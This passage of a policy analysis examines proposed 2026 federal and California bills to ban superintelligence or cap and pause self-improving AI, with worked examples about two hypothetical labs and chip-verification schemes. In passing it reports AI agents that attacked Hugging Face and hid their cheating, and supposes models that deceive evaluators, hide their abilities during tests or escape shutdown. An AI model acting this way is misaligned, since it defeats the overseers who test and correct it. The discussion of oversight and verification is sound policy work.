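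*Congress needs an AI framework now* (Fortune, 2026) replies that the worry about a patchwork of state laws "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. This is largely right for frontier developers, since New York and Illinois copied most of California's law and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to meet two reporting deadlines. The patchwork argument is stronger for small companies that face many different state rules on chatbots or hiring, but both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those rules in place.

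In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow pre-emption only in exchange for a strong federal framework. The group thinks the FRONTIER Act is better than the June draft but still needs critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). A stronger bill may be hard to enact because, Axios reports, the White House has been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies.

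A better argument for a national law is that companies would have to leave the country, not just move to another state, to avoid it. That helps only if the law covers B. The June draft would exempt B everywhere in the United States, and for three years no state could fill the gap.

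## Bills to ban superintelligence or pause self-improving AI

Several bills announced in late 2026 could cover Company B because they would restrict the development of dangerous AI directly, whatever a company earns or sells. Two are federal proposals to ban superintelligence or self-improving AI. The others come from two California state senators who want to slow or pause automated AI research.

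### The federal proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026 that would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

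The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution.

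Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act a few days later. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes its main provisions based on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would ban recursive self-improvement and any model that altered its basic goals, its containment or its shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

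Khanna's agency would license training as well as release, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report to it directly. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties. But the agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it might overlook a newcomer like B.

AI companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Insurance makes it more likely that a company can pay for a disaster, but requiring it doesn't by itself make the company strictly liable. B would never need this insurance because it never releases anything.

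### California's bills

State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7, 2026. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to the five labs "moving fastest", which Becker did not name. Each lab would publish monthly figures on how much computing power it used for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check them. The bill would cap the share of computing power labs could use for recursive self-improvement and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services, which already receives summaries under SB 53, would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

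Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes the limits differently. In its account, the office could step in only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then limit research and development, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay internal deployment, and make developers devote a set percentage of their computing power to reducing risk.

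If the limits apply from the start, Company A must obey them as soon as it finishes its large model. If they depend on a finding, A can carry on until officials have gathered enough evidence to make one, which could take much of the nine months. Either version would go further than SB 53, which gives the office no power to delay anything.

A cap on the *share* of computing power also has a weakness, because the amount allowed grows as a lab adds chips. If the cap for self-improvement is 10%, a lab with 100,000 chips can use 10,000 of them, and a lab that doubles its chips can use 20,000. The office would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the total steady. Even so, this kind of rule has some support from Gan's model of competing labs, in which a common limit on research computing reduced the risk far more than a mandatory share for safety.

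State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed temporarily pausing the development of recursive self-improvement. A separate McNerney measure would have evaluators from outside the company, whom an earlier bill provided for, continuously oversee AI development. That bill is probably SB 813, which created a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the December package also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

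Continuous oversight would fix the timing problem with Illinois's annual audit, whose report might arrive after A had finished. But it would constrain A only if the evaluators could stop the work, rather than just comment on it.

### Whether current models already count as superintelligent

Sanders and Casar's first definition doesn't say which humans to compare a model with. The best current models already write, translate, program and solve mathematics problems better than an average adult, and those could easily count as a broad range of tasks. The same models would outperform the leading expert in some fields but not in others. The wording would let a prosecutor argue for comparison with the average adult and a developer argue for comparison with leading experts.

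Accounts of the bill also differ on how capable a system must be for the ban to apply. The sponsors' summary says "match or exceed", but Roll Call and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describe systems that exceed human ability. A model that did most office work about as well as a competent employee would match people without exceeding them, and most researchers would call it artificial general intelligence, not superintelligence. If the law says "match", the ban begins considerably earlier than its name suggests.

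The phrase about easy modification extends the ban further. A model might fall short as a chatbot but qualify after a routine change, such as giving it software tools, removing its refusals or letting it compute for longer on each problem. A developer would therefore have to judge every model by what it could do after such changes, and might disagree with the government about which changes are easy.

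The sponsors clearly don't mean to outlaw today's chatbots. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of "medical breakthroughs", and a process for approving advanced models would be pointless if they were all illegal. American courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and they can strike down a law too vague for people to follow. With 20 years in prison at stake, a judge would probably refuse to apply the broadest reading. But the same doubts could help a developer whose model was dangerous escape punishment.

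The second definition describes the danger better, but it is almost impossible to test directly because evaluators can't let a model try to overthrow a government. They would have to infer the ability from narrower tests of hacking, persuasion and escape from shutdown. "Undermining" a government is also a much lower bar than disempowering humanity, and a model that could break into one federal agency's computers might meet it.

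According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. This provision is probably the broadest part of the bill. Any model that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Unless the full text sets a high threshold for each characteristic, the bill would ban existing models.

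Legislators could make such a bill clearer by naming the comparison group, the fields and the tests, and letting the department update them. Companies would then know what was illegal, but they would also know which test scores to stay just below. A model that could deceive its evaluators might also hide its abilities during the tests.

### Where coding help becomes self-improvement

Khanna's bill and the California bills need a different boundary. AI can contribute to its successor in many ways:

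- An engineer accepts a model's suggestions while writing training code.
- The model writes most of the code and a person reviews it.
- The model generates or grades the data used to train the next model.
- The model designs and runs experiments while people choose the research direction.
- The model launches its successor's training run and nobody reviews the decision.

Almost anyone would allow the first, and a ban on recursive self-improvement would surely cover the last. The ones in between are already common. Anthropic estimates that Claude helped with most of the company's research in August 2026 but did none of it fully autonomously, so a ban limited to fully autonomous research would have stopped nothing there that month. A ban that applied once a model wrote most of the code would stop ordinary work at every leading company.

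A narrow definition would also be easy to avoid. For example, A could pay an employee to approve everything its agents did. An employee who approved 480 changes in an eight-hour day would spend one minute on each and understand very little of the research, but A could still say that a human controlled it.

The law could instead measure how much work nobody reviewed, as Whitesides and Harrigan's monitoring bill would. That would be better than checking whether a human is involved at all, though the law would still need to define what counts as a review.

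Becker's cap on computing power needs an even more exact definition of self-improvement. Suppose A has 100,000 chips. It uses 10,000 to run its research agents, 60,000 for experiments the agents designed and 30,000 to train the next model. If only the agents' own computation counts as self-improvement, the share is 10%. If the experiments count too, it is 70%, and if the training run also counts, it is 100%. With a cap of 20%, A would comply easily under the first definition but have to stop most of its research under the other two, and its lawyers would argue over which one applies.

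The version of Becker's bill that depends on a finding partly avoids this problem, because officials would assess how fast AI was advancing before asking who or what was doing the work. They would still need to measure that speed, and METR's difficulties at Anthropic suggest that even evaluators with inside access can only estimate it roughly.

### What reports, inspectors and whistleblowers could reveal

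Monthly computing reports would help reveal sudden changes. When OpenAI moved computing power from Astra to other models in August, a report listing each model separately would have shown that its total computing use had hardly fallen. Officials could also compare a lab's figures with its chip purchases and electricity use, which would make a large undeclared project harder to hide.

The reports would be much worse at showing what the computation was for. If A trains a model to find errors in other models' code, it could describe the work as safety research, even though the same model could then speed up the development of A's next system. A lab facing a cap on one category has a strong incentive to put projects that are hard to classify in the other, so the independent evaluators would need access to the projects themselves, not just the totals.

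Inspectors inside the company could learn more by reading the logs that record which agent started a training run, checking whether a person had approved it, and asking researchers what the run was meant to achieve. Khanna's resident auditors would be well placed to do this, but they would need to be independent enough to report unwelcome findings about people they worked beside every day.

Some research would still be hard to detect. A team can develop a better training method through many small experiments, each of which might look unremarkable on a computing report, and then use that method in one large run. Employees are more likely than outsiders to know that the experiments are part of a plan to automate research.

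That makes whistleblowers important, especially for B, which might never appear on a list of the five fastest labs. But automated research may reduce the number of potential whistleblowers, since a company whose agents do most of the work needs fewer people who understand it. Khanna's criminal penalties could also discourage an engineer who had disabled a safeguard from coming forward, unless the law offered some protection for reporting it.

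### Moving the work elsewhere

If California restricted automated research, A could move the work to Texas. Its researchers might refuse to go, and the concentration of AI talent around San Francisco gives the state some bargaining power. But agents can run in any data centre, so the more of its research A automates, the fewer people it has to move. California could respond by covering any company that does business in the state. This would give the state some power over A, which has customers there, but none over B once B had left.

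B couldn't avoid a federal ban by moving to Texas. It could still move abroad, but it would need somewhere to run about 100,000 advanced chips and a government willing to host it. Sanders, Casar and Khanna all include export controls in their plans, which could make the chips harder to get. Export law might also stop B from taking an existing model's weights, but its researchers could still use what they know to train another model abroad.

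Neither federal bill could directly bind a Chinese developer in China, so both call for international agreements. Sanders and Casar want to prevent superintelligence everywhere, and Khanna has separately called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause before such an agreement exists.

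### What an international limit would have to verify

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Because the parties wouldn't trust one another, they would track AI chips and check what people used them for.

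*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including this one. Those that prohibit training above a fixed amount of computation set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest limit would forbid even A's small distilled model. The highest would allow A to train its large model, or even a model more than twice as large.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that known chips are not used for anything forbidden, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that nobody has hidden a stock of existing chips.

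They think the first task is feasible. Seven of the eight proposals would put inspectors on site, and most add cameras, checks built into the chips, or reruns of declared work to check that the declarations are accurate. If doubts remained, officials could cut the power. The second task is also feasible for now because few companies make the necessary parts and machines. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory.

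Finding hidden chips is the hardest part of enforcing a ban or pause. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It searched only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller data centres are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

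A rough calculation shows why the limit matters. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a hidden site with 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^18 per second.

| Training limit | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 4 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 9½ months |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 8 years |

Breaking a training limit of 10^27 operations would take a much larger site or much more time than breaking a limit of 10^24, so inspectors would have time to find the run. A run that broke the lower limit could be over before anyone became suspicious. A low limit therefore forbids more of the dangerous models but is much harder to enforce.

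Better algorithms make this worse over time. If efficiency keeps doubling every 16 months, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^24 in about nine years. A treaty would have to lower its limit to keep prohibiting that capability, and violations would gradually become undetectable. Automated research could shorten those nine years considerably, which is a reason to restrict research as well as training. But research is harder to monitor than chips, and only two of the eight proposals would keep track of where AI researchers work.

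Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible, not whether governments would let foreign inspectors into their data centres. They also leave out consumer graphics cards. Their findings are encouraging about large training runs but give little reason for confidence about small ones.

### Companies A and B under a federal ban and Becker's bill

| | Sanders and Casar's bill | Becker's bill |
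|---|---|---|
| Train the large model | Neither A nor B may start during the pause, if the model counts as "advanced" | A and B may train it, within any limits the state sets |
| Use it to automate research | Illegal for both during the pause, and permanently if the model counts as superintelligent | A waits, reports monthly and stays under a cap; so does B if the state counts it among the five fastest labs |
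| Sell A's small model | Needs federal approval if it counts as "advanced" | No known restriction |

The pause would affect both companies immediately, because officials wouldn't have to prove that a model was superintelligent. It would also have no fixed end, so if the department took two years to write its rules, A and B would have to wait that long.

The penalties would finally be large enough to matter. Suppose A is worth $200 billion, ten times its annual revenue. A 1% chance of dissolution would then cost it an expected $2 billion, slightly more than the $1.8 billion it would lose from a nine-month delay at the assumed rate. B has no revenue to fine, but its managers could go to prison and its investors could lose their $5 billion. Most of this deterrence depends on the government finding out about violations and on a definition clear enough to convict somebody.

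Becker's bill would slow A without stopping it. If A had planned to spend 80% of its computing power on automated research and the state capped it at 20%, nine months of work would take three years, assuming progress depended only on computing power. The bill would not affect B until the state discovered it. A list of the five fastest labs is a sensible way to spare small companies, but it works only if the state knows about all the candidates, and internal models don't appear on public benchmarks.

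### The arguments for and against

The sponsors cite the companies' own warnings. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar added that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments that companies base on their own tolerance for risk. Some employees agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. He supported the bill because, he said, superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

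A pause on advanced models could slow innovation considerably, since it would delay useful medical and scientific work along with the dangerous kind. The effect depends on what the law restricts. A narrow rule on automated AI research would still let companies sell their existing models and use them to study diseases. A permanent ban on any system that matches people at a broad range of tasks would prevent much more useful work.

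Competition with China is the objection most likely to decide whether Washington adopts a ban or pause. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead. If Chinese models are only about 90 days behind, as some estimates suggest, a six-month American pause could let China take the lead. Export controls might slow Chinese developers too, but perhaps not quickly enough. The objection is weaker if nobody can control a superintelligence, since the country that built one first would then be in as much danger as everyone else. Sanders and Trump disagree more about whether superintelligence can be controlled than about how fast Chinese research is moving.

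Even some people who share the sponsors' fears worry that the bill is too broad. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". That criticism seems fair, because existing models could easily fall under the list of precursors.

Companies could also challenge these laws on free speech grounds. In a 2000 case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A law that stopped researchers from publishing a training method would be vulnerable to this argument. A limit on running 100,000 chips would be easier to defend as a restriction on conduct, much as the government can restrict laboratory work without banning chemistry papers. Mandatory public reports would be harder to defend than a chip limit, because they make companies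 speak, but easier to defend than a ban on publishing.

### The chances of passage

According to Fortune, the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. It would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and Trump has spoken of winning the race to superintelligence rather than stopping it.

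California's bills have a better chance of becoming law. The Legislature has already passed one strict frontier AI bill, SB 1047, and Becker's bill has the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI. Bonta said he was not counting on Congress to act. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor would decide whether to sign the bills. In Congress, however, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would pre-empt Becker's cap.

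Even if Becker's bill passes in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Company A could start its nine months of research in early 2027 and finish before the state had the power to delay it.
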